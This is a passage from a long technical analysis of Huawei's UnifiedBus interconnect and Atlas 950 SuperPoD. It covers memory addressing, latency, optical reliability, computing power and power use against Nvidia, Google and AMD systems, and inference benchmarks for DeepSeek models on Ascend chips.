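The saving matters because a network card can keep only about 256 kilobytes of data on its own chip, according to Bojie Li. For 1,024 local programs and 1,024 remote ones, RoCE needs 537 megabytes of records, while UnifiedBus needs 111 kilobytes. When the records don't fit, the card has to fetch them from the server's memory, which adds roughly a microsecond to each operation. For a machine with 8,192 chips, this saving may well matter more than the faster load.

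UnifiedBus also lets a program decide whether its operations have to happen in order. RoCE normally insists on it, so one delayed packet can hold up everything behind it. When chips add up corrections during training, the order rarely matters, since 2 + 3 + 4 gives the same total as 4 + 2 + 3. (With rounding, the results can differ very slightly.)

The way UnifiedBus handles loads and stores may get harder to maintain as systems grow. Networks usually have a transport layer, which replaces lost data and slows senders down when there is congestion. UnifiedBus has one too, but Wei's *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, a set of slides from Huawei's network laboratory, shows that loads and stores bypass it to save time and rely on simpler controls between neighbouring devices. Wei writes that larger and more complex systems will need new control mechanisms, and invites academics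 to develop them, but doesn't say at what size the problem becomes serious.

### What does unified memory addressing mean?

Unified memory addressing lets a program use one kind of address for memory anywhere in the system. It doesn't require a single list numbering every byte across all the chips. *A Story of Unified Bus* explains that such a list is simple for the hardware but very hard to maintain as machines are added. Under UnifiedBus, each chip gives local addresses only to the remote blocks it needs, as NPU 7 did above.

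陶 gives the address space of a 1,024-chip system as 256 terabytes. A 48-bit address can cover exactly that much, and Huawei quotes the same figure for the memory pool of a different machine built from CPUs, so it is probably an addressing limit rather than the amount of memory installed. If a full Atlas 950 has the same limit, no single program could address all of its 1,152 terabytes at once.

Unified addressing does not strictly need UnifiedBus either. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) describes software that also provides unified addressing over RoCE. UnifiedBus adds speed, and hardware that can carry out an ordinary load or store across machines.

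UnifiedBus lets processors share resources. In an ordinary server, the CPU controls most transfers, and neighbouring servers can't easily use the server's spare memory. With UnifiedBus, any device can start a transfer to any other, which engineers call peer-to-peer access. Huawei's software can then let one machine use another's free memory, or move rarely used data to a distant node to make room for more urgent data. It can also combine memory from several nodes for a program that needs more than 3 terabytes. Because the CPUs have their own blades, the ratio of CPUs to NPUs can vary by job.

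This pool could hold language models' KV caches. If a thousand users ask questions about the same long document, one chip can process the document and store the result. Other chips can then fetch it instead of repeating the work.

Still, "one computer" is partly a figure of speech, because remote memory is slower than local memory. In Bojie Li's simulation, reading the memory took 30 of the 500 nanoseconds, and the rest was spent getting there and back. The delay between real cabinets is longer. Xu put it at 2.1 microseconds, in which time an Ascend 950 could in theory do 2 billion FP8 operations. Programmers therefore have to keep the data that a chip uses most often in its own memory.

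Another problem is keeping copies of data up to date. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. If NPU 7 caches a number from NPU 5,000 and another chip then changes the original, NPU 7's copy is out of date. UnifiedBus deals with this by letting many chips read a piece of data but only one at a time change it, after the others have discarded their copies. According to Huawei's reference design, software has to help with this across machines. One of the design's services, used for KV caches among other things, guarantees only weak consistency, so a chip may briefly read old data.

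Faults can also spread in ways they don't between separate computers. If NPU 5,000 fails while other chips are waiting for its memory, they may all get stuck. *A Story of Unified Bus* calls this a large "blast radius" and lists it among the disadvantages of loads and stores. Huawei says its management software protects the shared memory from faults in other nodes and achieves 99.99% availability, but it gives no test results for this.

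### Which latency is which?

Huawei's latency figures for UnifiedBus differ, but they cover different things. Xu gave 2.1 microseconds between NPUs in different cabinets, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology. 陶 gives 3 microseconds for a UnifiedBus round trip in the 1,024-chip system that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai. Huawei also advertises delays of hundreds of nanoseconds for the TaiShan 950, which has at most 16 nodes and so needs much shorter paths.

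If Xu's figure of 2.1 microseconds covers one direction only, a round trip takes at least 4.2 microseconds, which is more than the 3 microseconds 陶 reports. More likely, both figures cover the round trip. Xu's could then be a best case and 陶's a rounder or more cautious figure for a real machine. This is only a plausible reading, because neither gives the measurement conditions.

Latency per hop is smaller still, because it covers only the step from one device to the next. If each hop takes 200 nanoseconds, a path of five hops takes 1 microsecond each way, or 2 for the round trip, which is close to Xu's figure. The fibre adds about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so a 50-metre cable adds half a microsecond to a round trip, a delay that better chips cannot remove.

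### How much time do the faster links save?

The exchange that dominates the traffic in Liao and colleagues' example combines the chips' partial results for a layer. The paper gives its size as 360 megabytes. Suppose a chip has to send and receive that amount.

At 2 terabytes a second, moving 360 megabytes takes 0.18 milliseconds. But if the 2 terabytes include both directions, as Epoch AI believes, the chip can send only 1 terabyte a second, and the exchange takes 0.36 milliseconds. If each chip instead had one 400-gigabit-a-second port on an ordinary network, the port would carry 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. The exchange would then take 7.2 milliseconds, 20 times as long as at 1 terabyte a second. AAP's *Huawei Unveils the Upgraded Xinghe AI Fabric 2.0 Solution* describes a Huawei switch with 128 such ports.

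Liao and colleagues count 4,992 of these exchanges, apparently for each training step. Together they would take 1.8 seconds over UnifiedBus and 36 seconds over the ordinary network. The real saving would be smaller, since chips can often calculate while data is moving, and engineers would avoid sending this traffic over a slow network if they could. The 1.8 seconds applies only if the chips share a cabinet. A chip can use only 16 of its 72 lanes to reach another cabinet, so each exchange would take about 1.6 milliseconds.

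The gain is much smaller for short messages. Ten kilobytes take 10 nanoseconds to send over UnifiedBus and 200 over the ordinary port. Adding Xu's delays of 2.1 and 3 microseconds gives totals of 2.11 and 3.2 microseconds, so UnifiedBus is only about 1.5 times as fast. The speedup for real models could be closer to 20 times or to 1.5, depending on how their work is divided among the chips, and has to be measured.

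### Joining SuperPoDs into a SuperCluster

For still larger systems, Huawei plans to connect 64 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs into a SuperCluster of about 524,000 chips in more than 10,000 cabinets. To link the SuperPoDs, Huawei returns to scaling out over a more ordinary network. They can communicate through RoCE or through UBoE, which carries UnifiedBus traffic over Ethernet.

UBoE is a compromise that lets customers keep their existing Ethernet switches and use the same protocol inside and outside the SuperPoD. Xu recommended it over RoCE because it has a lower delay on an idle network, is more reliable, and needs fewer switches and optical modules. Xu gave no figures for these advantages. RoCE's advantage is that much more equipment already supports it.

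A slower network may be good enough at this level. Engineers can put one or more complete copies of a model in each SuperPoD, so that only the corrections travel between them. In the example from Liao and colleagues, data parallelism moves 44 gigabytes, compared with nearly 1,800 for tensor parallelism. An ordinary 400-gigabit port could carry the 44 gigabytes in 0.9 seconds. Xu said the half-million chips would also work "as one machine", but that claim is much looser here than for a single SuperPoD.

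In *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, 杨 (2026) reports a similar choice between UnifiedBus and RoCE for the next generation. Two layers of switches would connect up to 512,000 chips in a Clos network, where each machine has several equivalent routes to every other. Huawei says it could reach a million chips by also spreading traffic over parallel networks.

### Why are optical links a problem?

An optical module turns electrical signals into laser light, and another at the far end of the fibre turns the light back into electrical signals. Ordinary modules plug into the edge of a circuit board, some distance from the processor. The signal gets distorted on its way across the board, so the module needs extra circuits to clean it up. Those circuits and the laser both use power. Lasers also wear out, and dust or a loose connector can interrupt the light.

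Even if each module is fairly reliable, a system with many of them will fail often. If a link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure every 26 minutes. Liao and colleagues estimate that a conventional network for about 8,000 NPUs would have 633 failures a year, 574 of them from optical cables. They estimate 89 a year for UB-Mesh, which would increase the average time between failures from 13.8 hours to 98.5.

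However, UB-Mesh gets most of this improvement by using 93% fewer optical modules than the conventional design. The Atlas 950 has optical links between all its cabinets, so the estimate doesn't apply to it, and Huawei had to make the optics themselves more reliable.

Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by redesigning components and partly by adding protection to the protocol. The hardware can detect a fault on an optical path in roughly 100 nanoseconds and switch to another path. A chip sending 1 terabyte a second would transmit about 100 kilobytes in that time, little enough to send again. Xu said short interruptions would not disrupt applications. Huawei has not published the measurements behind the factor of 100, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from parts failing less often and how much from the system hiding failures.

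UB-Mesh also copes with faults by sending data along longer routes when the shortest one is broken, and it warns the affected chips directly instead of relaying the warning from neighbour to neighbour. The paper describes a 65th NPU in each cabinet as a spare. If one of the other 64 fails, the spare takes over its work through a switch, with slightly more delay. Huawei's announcements of the Atlas 950 mention only 64 NPUs in a cabinet.

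### Moving the optics closer to the chip

Huawei's next generation, the Atlas 960E, uses near-packaged optics. The part that produces the light, which Huawei named Hi-ONE, sits right beside the processor's package. The electrical signal travels a much shorter path, so it is less distorted and takes less power to clean up. Copper still connects chips that are close together.

Huawei's figures for replacing 48,000 ordinary modules with 5,500 of these engines are at least consistent. Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 terabits a second and each module 0.8, so the engines have slightly more total capacity than the modules they replace. The saving of 550 kilowatts is about 11 watts per module removed.

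Fewer parts should also mean fewer faults, but each fault could be more serious because a failed Hi-ONE takes out nine times as much capacity as a failed ordinary module. Huawei expects the Atlas 960E to be available 99.8% of the time, which would mean about 17 hours out of service a year.

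## How does its claimed computing power compare with rival systems?

According to the manufacturers' own specifications, a full Atlas 950 has about 6.5 times the FP8 computing power of Nvidia's newest rack, but only about a fifth that of a Google system. The Google system was already public when Huawei called its own machine the most powerful in the world.

### Where the totals come from

Xu's totals for computing power, memory and link bandwidth each equal the figure for a single Ascend 950DT multiplied by 8,192. Huawei's total of 1,152 terabytes of memory would be 1,180 if it counted 1,000 gigabytes to the terabyte, as Nvidia does.

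The bandwidth total, 16.4 petabytes a second, needs the most care because it counts each byte sent between chips twice, once when it leaves and once when it arrives. Lockwood's reference notes on Ascend, based on a Huawei white paper, confirm that each chip's 2 terabytes a second include both sending and receiving. The 8,192 chips can therefore deliver at most about 8 petabytes a second to one another. Nvidia and Google count their links the same way, so the ratios between the companies' figures are still usable.

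Zuhair's coverage of Barcelona mistakes the 16 exaFLOPS for a 16-bit figure, as do the earlier *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Atlas 950 & 960 SuperPoD AI Servers* (Zuhair, 2025) and TechRadar's *Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD vs Nvidia DGX SuperPOD vs AMD Instinct*. Huawei's product page lists 31.1 petaFLOPS in 16-bit formats for a cabinet of 64 chips. That comes to about 4 exaFLOPS for 128 cabinets, so the mistake overstates the machine's 16-bit computing power fourfold.

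The same page lists each cabinet at 58.8 petaFLOPS in FP8, so 128 of them would reach 7.5 exaFLOPS instead of 8.2. According to Lockwood, Huawei sells the 950DT in three speed grades, and the fastest is slightly faster than Xu promised. The listed cabinet speed matches the middle grade.

### What did Huawei compare it with?

Xu compared the Atlas 950 with the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned to launch in late 2026. He said Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor would have about 8.5 times the computing power of a Huawei 950DT.

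Even that comparison overstates how well Huawei's chip performs against Nvidia's. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) explains that the "144" in Nvidia's earlier name for the system counted dies, and that each GPU package contains two. The 950DT also has two processor dies in a package, so Xu was counting packages for Huawei and dies for Nvidia. He probably didn't intend to mislead, since Nvidia had chosen the name. When packages are counted for both systems, Huawei has 114 times as many, but each Nvidia package does 17 times as much computing as a Huawei one.

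Nvidia went back to counting GPU packages in January 2026, so the system is now called the Vera Rubin NVL72. An Nvidia director told journalists that the change was for consistency with the previous generation. According to The Decoder, Nvidia now plans to use the old name, NVL144, for a different rack with 144 of its later Rubin Ultra GPUs.

In *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, Jin (2026) confused the two racks. Jin also repeated the 6.7-fold lead while describing a smaller Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips and 1 exaFLOPS in FP8, which has less computing power than the Nvidia rack in Xu's comparison.

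Xu understated Huawei's lead in memory. Nvidia's rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and its CPUs can have up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory. Xu claimed a 15-fold lead, which is the result of dividing Huawei's HBM alone by Nvidia's HBM and ordinary memory combined. In HBM alone, the lead is 57-fold, or 38-fold with the 96-gigabyte chips that Huawei now lists.

Nvidia's specifications have changed since Xu's speech. Nvidia now lists the rack at 1.26 exaFLOPS in FP8, up from 1.2. But it has lowered the bandwidth of the links between GPUs to 216 terabytes a second, from the 260 it promised in January, and the memory bandwidth of each GPU from 22 terabytes a second to 19.2. With Nvidia's current figures, Huawei's lead in computing power is 6.5-fold using the speed Huawei announced, or 6-fold using the speed on its product page.

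Nvidia advertises 3.6 exaFLOPS for FP4 inference but labels this figure "sparse" in a footnote. A sparse figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the work, typically multiplications by zero, which suits only some models. The dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is 2.52 exaFLOPS. Huawei's FP4 lead is therefore 4.6-fold using the sparse figure or 6.5-fold using the dense one. AMD used the dense figure when it compared its own rack with Nvidia's, and that seems the better choice here too.

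Xu also said the Atlas 950 would still be ahead "on all fronts" of the NVL576, a rack due in 2027. Nvidia promised 5 exaFLOPS in FP8 and 15 in FP4 for that rack, Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025. Xu's figures are higher than both, though by only 9% in FP4. At the speed listed on Huawei's product page, however, the full Atlas 950 would reach 14.6 exaFLOPS in FP4, slightly less than a single NVL576 rack.

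### Is it the world's most powerful SuperPoD?

Huawei's claim was wrong when Xu made it, at least by the measures Huawei chose. Based on "publicly announced product roadmaps from peers in the industry", Huawei (2025) said its SuperPoDs would lead in number of processors, total computing power, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth. But Google had announced its Ironwood system five months earlier, in April 2025.

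Google groups its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), into pods. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, each with 4.6 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 192 gigabytes of memory. That comes to 42.5 exaFLOPS and about 1,770 terabytes. Ironwood therefore beats the announced Atlas 950 on three of Huawei's four measures, but Huawei leads on link bandwidth, with 16.4 petabytes a second compared with Google's 11.1.

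Huawei could reply that a pod is a different kind of machine. Its definition of a SuperPoD requires shared memory addresses, and an Ironwood chip links directly to only six neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) says that data may need 16 such steps in a block of 1,024 chips, which slows down mixture-of-experts models. Huawei's network may well handle these models' traffic better. But the original claim was about size, and the network would have to be far better to make up for a fivefold deficit in peak computing power.

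Google has since announced a larger system for training, the TPU 8t, which has 9,600 chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says it reaches 121 exaFLOPS. This is an FP4 figure, 7.4 times Huawei's. Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the chip's throughput, so the FP8 figure is probably about 60 exaFLOPS. Vahdat also says the new pod has nearly three times the computing power of the old one, but he seems to be comparing FP4 on the new pod with FP8 on the old. In FP8, the gain would be only about 1.4-fold.

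Even Google's smaller inference system, the TPU 8i, may have more computing power than the Atlas 950. Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists up to 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips. However, Gupta and Mugazambi list the same per-chip speed for FP4, so the FP8 total could be lower.

AMD's new Helios rack is closer to Nvidia's in design. It has 72 GPUs and delivers 1.4 exaFLOPS in FP8, according to AMD (2026). Reports differ on when it will be available. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* says it is in production, with deployments starting in the second half of 2026. The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) reports that only engineering samples are expected in that period, with mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

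| System | Chips | FP8 exaFLOPS | HBM (TB) | Power (MW) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 8.2 | 1,180 | – | Planned for Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 950, 128 cabinets as now listed | 8,192 | 7.5 | 786 | 12.8, processor cabinets only | Larger than the product page offers |
| Atlas 950, 16 cabinets as now listed | 1,024 | 0.94 | 98 | 1.6, processor cabinets only | On Huawei's product page |
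| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.26 | 20.7 | 0.227 | In full production |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1.4 | 31 | – | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42.5 | 1,770 | Nearly 10 | On Google Cloud |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | About 60 | 2,070 | – | Promised for 2026 |

All the computing figures in the table are theoretical peaks. The figures for 8,192 Huawei chips are also projected from the specification of one chip or one cabinet, and the FP8 figure for the TPU 8t is an estimate. Google Cloud's documentation still lists Ironwood as the latest TPU available to customers.

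The 16-cabinet version, the largest on Huawei's product page, has about three-quarters of the FP8 computing power of a single Nvidia rack. One copy of the page lists it at 0.9 exaFLOPS and another at 1 exaFLOPS. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that Huawei exhibited one in Shanghai in July 2026, where it filled a row of 20 cabinets.

### Comparing a rack with a room

Customers who need more computing power than one Nvidia rack provides can buy more racks. Seven racks, with 504 GPUs in total, have a peak of 8.8 exaFLOPS in FP8, which is more than the full Atlas 950. One Nvidia rack has as much computing power as 21 of the cabinets that make up Huawei's system.

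Xu's comparison makes more sense as a statement about scaling up, because the fastest links between Rubin GPUs now on sale only connect GPUs in the same rack. A Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with others in its rack but only 0.45 terabytes a second with GPUs elsewhere. If a model were spread over seven racks, some of its traffic would have to use these much slower connections.

But Huawei's network may also slow down between cabinets. If the Atlas 950 divides its links as the UB-Mesh design does, each chip has about 0.44 terabytes a second for traffic outside its cabinet, almost exactly what a Rubin GPU has outside its rack. For that traffic, the difference between the Atlas 950 and a group of Nvidia racks would be smaller than it looks from the totals. Huawei's chips could still use one another's memory directly across cabinets, and because each does much less arithmetic, it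 would have far more bandwidth per operation.

A fairer comparison would use a complete Nvidia installation. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard unit of 16 racks with 1,152 GPUs and 331 terabytes of HBM, designed for a 5-megawatt supply. Its peak is 20 exaFLOPS in FP8, about 2.5 times that of the full Atlas 950. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* covers a larger Nvidia installation with 40 racks. The 60 exaFLOPS in the title are almost certainly a sparse FP4 figure, since 16 NVL72 racks alone would supply 57.6 exaFLOPS.

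Nvidia is also extending its fastest links beyond the rack. The Decoder reports a version with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, each with about 100 petaFLOPS in FP4. Together they would have a peak of 57.6 exaFLOPS, 3.5 times the Atlas 950's. Like Huawei's system, this version is still a plan, but it makes Xu's confidence about "the next few years" look misplaced even without counting Google.

### What does each chip, watt and square metre deliver?

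Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 17.5 petaFLOPS of FP8 computing power, 19 times the speed Huawei's product page lists for the 950DT. Google's Ironwood chip has about 5 times as much as the 950DT, and AMD's chip has 21 times as much. Epoch AI calculates that the Ascend 950 has about half the FP8 computing power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. It expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's software is more mature.

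Huawei compares better on other measures. A Rubin GPU is about 8 times as fast as a 950DT in 16-bit formats, where the gap is smaller because Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into formats with fewer bits. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 times as high. In ordinary decode, where memory is the bottleneck, the full Atlas 950 can read as much data per second as 23 Nvidia racks, so Xu's 6.7-fold figure understates its lead for this kind of work.

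Nvidia's chips use more electricity than Huawei's. Nvidia sets aside 227 kilowatts for a rack at its highest power setting, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU including the rack's other parts. Huawei's cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 per chip. Because a Rubin GPU needs about twice the power, its advantage per watt is about half its advantage per chip. Per kilowatt, Nvidia's rack provides 9.4 times as much FP8 computing, 4.1 times as much 16-bit computing, and 2.4 times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's cabinet.

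These ratios are approximate. Nvidia's 227 kilowatts is a ceiling, while Huawei doesn't say whether its 100 kilowatts is a maximum or a typical load. Nvidia's figure also covers the switches that join its GPUs, while Huawei puts some of its network in separate cabinets. Both differences suggest the true gap is, if anything, larger. Towson estimates that a complete Atlas 950 draws 15 to 19 megawatts, which would put the gap at up to about 14-fold in FP8.

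Huawei also does poorly against Google's Ironwood, another room-sized machine, so a difference in system size doesn't explain the gap. Google put a full pod at nearly 10 megawatts when it announced the system, and XPU.pub likewise judges that the chip needs about as much power as one of Nvidia's previous-generation Blackwell chips. At that power, Ironwood would deliver at least 4.25 petaFLOPS in FP8 per kilowatt, about 7 times as much as Huawei's cabinet.

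Huawei also seems to have lost ground in computing power per watt since its last generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's rack at the time delivered 2.3 times as much computing power per watt as CloudMatrix384. That comparison presumably used a 16-bit format, and the gap in that format is now about 4-fold.

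How much the power use matters depends on where the machine is installed. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 128 processor cabinets at full power for a year would cost about $9 million. The chips would cost $164 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, so the electricity bill alone would probably not deter a buyer. Finding a single site that can supply 13 megawatts or more may be a bigger obstacle, especially if seven Nvidia racks could provide the same peak computing power using 1.6 megawatts.

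The difference in floor space is larger still. Huawei's 160 cabinets occupy 1,000 square metres, or 6.25 square metres per cabinet including the space around it. With the same space per rack, seven Nvidia racks would need about 44 square metres, so Huawei needs roughly 25 times the floor area for the same peak FP8 performance. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) likewise describes Nvidia's system as a compute rack and a switch rack that together need just several square metres. Dense racks need more cooling and power equipment nearby, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

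### How does the SuperCluster compare?

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster has a projected peak of 524 exaFLOPS in FP8. Xu said it would "unequivocally be the world's most powerful computing cluster", with 2.5 times the processors and 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus, the cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. But Colossus was already running in 2025, more than a year before Huawei planned to start selling the SuperCluster.

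Other companies had already announced more computing power. Tom's Hardware cites an Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia GPUs, introduced in 2024, with up to 2.4 zettaFLOPS in FP4 (a zettaFLOPS is 1,000 exaFLOPS). Huawei's SuperCluster would have about 1 zettaFLOPS. Even if Oracle's figure assumes sparsity and the dense figure is half as high, it is still higher than Huawei's. In April 2026, Gupta and Mugazambi reported that Google could connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one network with over 1.7 zettaFLOPS, again apparently in FP4. That is about 1.6 times Huawei's figure with a quarter of the chips.

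Power consumption is a much bigger problem at this scale. The processor cabinets in the SuperCluster's 64 SuperPoDs would draw about 820 megawatts, excluding communications cabinets and cooling. Nvidia advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 700 exaFLOPS in FP8, which would outperform the SuperCluster with less than an eighth of the electricity.

Nvidia's figure is too generous, however. At 227 kilowatts each, the 556 racks would need 126 megawatts, so the site could not run them all at full power. Nvidia relies on software to share the supply among the racks, assuming that they rarely all need full power at once. A more cautious estimate uses Supermicro's standard unit. Matching the SuperCluster's 524 exaFLOPS would take 26 of these units and a supply of 130 megawatts. Huawei would still need at least six times as much power. Tom's Hardware estimates that the SuperCluster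 would cover 64,000 square metres, about the area of nine football pitches.

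## How well do Huawei's linked systems run real models?

Huawei's previous SuperPoD, the Atlas 900 A3, serves large language models to cloud customers. In Huawei's own tests, it ran them at close to the speed of Nvidia's H100. There is much less evidence about the performance of the Atlas 950. DeepSeek has published figures from two hours of live traffic on Ascend 950 chips, but no one appears to have published measurements of training on those chips, or of any model running on a machine with 8,192 of them. Huawei's most ambitious training figures are simulations, projections or design targets.

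### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips

The most detailed study is *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its authors work for Huawei and for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that helped tune the software. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 Ascend 910C chips in a CloudMatrix384.

Ninety-six chips handled prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 handled decode as a single group. The cache sat in the ordinary memory of the CPUs in the same servers, where any NPU could reach it over UnifiedBus. Each 910C has two dies, so the decode group had 320 dies, each holding one expert per layer. The model has 256 selectable experts in each layer, and the remaining 64 dies held spare copies of some of them and copies of another expert that every token uses. Each die therefore had to read only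 a small part of the model from memory, but every token's data had to travel to its experts and back in each layer.

With 4,096 tokens of context, each decode chip produced 1,943 tokens a second. It served 96 requests at once, and each user got a new token every 49.4 milliseconds, just under the engineers' 50-millisecond limit. When they tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip could handle only 8 requests at once, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second.

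Even the 1,943 figure depends on an assumption. On each pass, the system guesses one token further ahead and keeps the guess if the model confirms it. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right, which gives an average of 1.7 tokens per pass. The prefill figure in their summary, 6,688 tokens a second per chip, is more hypothetical because it assumes that the work is spread perfectly evenly over the experts. Without that assumption, the figure is 5,655.

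They also tested the two stages separately. At the reported speeds, with 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers, the decode chips could finish about 1,200 requests a second, but the prefill chips could prepare only about 130. A real service with this traffic would need to divide the chips differently between the two stages, or use a cache to avoid most of the prefill.

The 910C can't calculate in FP8, so the engineers converted most of the model's heavy calculations to INT8, a format of 8-bit whole numbers. This did little harm to the model's scores, which were never more than 0.8 points below those of DeepSeek's own service on any of 16 benchmarks.

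### Is it faster than Nvidia's chips?

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with figures others had published for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version Nvidia made for China. They didn't run the Nvidia chips themselves. In the table below, SGLang is open-source software for serving models, and the 910C's prefill figure is the one without perfect balance.

| Chip and source of figures | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Prefill per peak teraFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode per peak teraFLOPS | Time per token (ms) |
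|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 49.4 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 55.6 |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 | about 50 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 | about 50.2 |

The comparison used the same model throughout, with roughly the same context length and time per token. The software and the number of simultaneous requests differed. SGLang's H100s and the H800s in DeepSeek's test profile each decoded 128 requests at a time, while Huawei's chips each decoded 96, a difference that favours Nvidia in total output.

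In raw output, the 910C is about a tenth slower than the H100 in both prefill and decode. It leads only when output is divided by each chip's peak computing power, which is about a quarter lower for the 910C. That measure is sensible for prefill but much less useful for decode, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The chips have nearly equal bandwidth, at 3.2 terabytes a second for the 910C and 3.35 for the H100, so the calculation improves the 910C's decode result because the chip lacks computing power that decode would only partly have used.

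Even in prefill, the 910C's ordinary result is less efficient than the best H800 result. It is more efficient only when Zuo and colleagues assume perfect balance, although they argue that DeepSeek's test profile may also reflect nearly ideal conditions. Getting within a tenth of an H100 is still respectable, but buyers pay for tokens and chips, so a low theoretical peak doesn't benefit them.

### From a test to a cloud service

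Huawei Cloud's engineers described their commercial service on the same hardware in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025). They report 2,400 tokens a second per chip at 50 milliseconds per token, about a quarter more than Zuo and colleagues reported. But their test used shorter prompts of 2,000 tokens, forced every answer to be the same length, and finished all the prefill before decoding began. The system also guessed upcoming tokens correctly 90% of the time. At 70%, the same passes would have produced about 2,150 tokens a second.

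Their production example, which used 128 chips and prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, averaging 13,000, is more informative. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then 34.8 milliseconds for each further one, or about 29 tokens a second, which is comfortably faster than people read. The team gives no output per chip for this setup, so it is unclear how much meeting the tighter limit reduces output.

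Communication takes a large share of the time even over UnifiedBus. In the 2,400-token test, sending data to the experts and collecting the results took about 36% of each decode pass. Collecting them took 312 microseconds on average but almost 3 milliseconds at worst, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

The same dependence makes failures disruptive. At first, the xDeepServe team restarted a whole cluster whenever one NPU failed. Later they let prefill and decode recover separately, and found ways to keep decoding with fewer chips. After a brief network fault, the system can now go back one step and recalculate the latest tokens. If part of a chip's memory fails, the software can block off that part, though a few users' requests are lost.

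### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950

DeepSeek has provided the best evidence so far for the new chip. In October 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). At the start of December, it added the production code for Ascend and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Over two hours, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

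The system processed 98,000-token prompts in 277 milliseconds, but the chips didn't have to read most of those tokens. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that 97.2% of the input was already cached from earlier requests, leaving an average of about 2,750 new tokens per prompt. This is realistic for AI agents, which keep resending the same long history with a little added at the end, but it tests DeepSeek's cache at least as much as Huawei's chips.

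The speed of 138 tokens a second is nearly five times what Huawei Cloud's production example gave each user on the 910C. Much of the difference may come from the model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Nvidia gives 13 billion for V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash. Nvidia also reports more than 150 tokens a second per user for the much larger V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. It ran that model on its GB200 NVL72, a rack from the generation before Vera Rubin. Nvidia's older rack seems to be a little faster, even with a model that uses almost four times as many parameters for each token. Neither company says how many users shared each chip at these speeds, so the figures don't show which system produces more tokens in total.

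DeepSeek's revenue figure is a rough substitute. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports revenue of 118 yuan, or about $17, per card per hour at off-peak prices. If the card was a 950DT and cost the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks of such hours. But the revenue also has to pay for the rest of the machine, electricity, staff and quiet periods. DeepSeek is not a neutral judge, because it chose which two hours to publish and plans to buy more of these chips. Still, a company that serves its own customers on a chip has good reason to find out whether the chip works.

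The result reveals little about linking thousands of chips. 科技日报 says the traffic ran on an Ascend SuperPoD but doesn't give the system's size. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide from the widely used open-source serving project vLLM, the original V4-Flash fits on one server with eight 950DTs.

### How much of the peak does training use?

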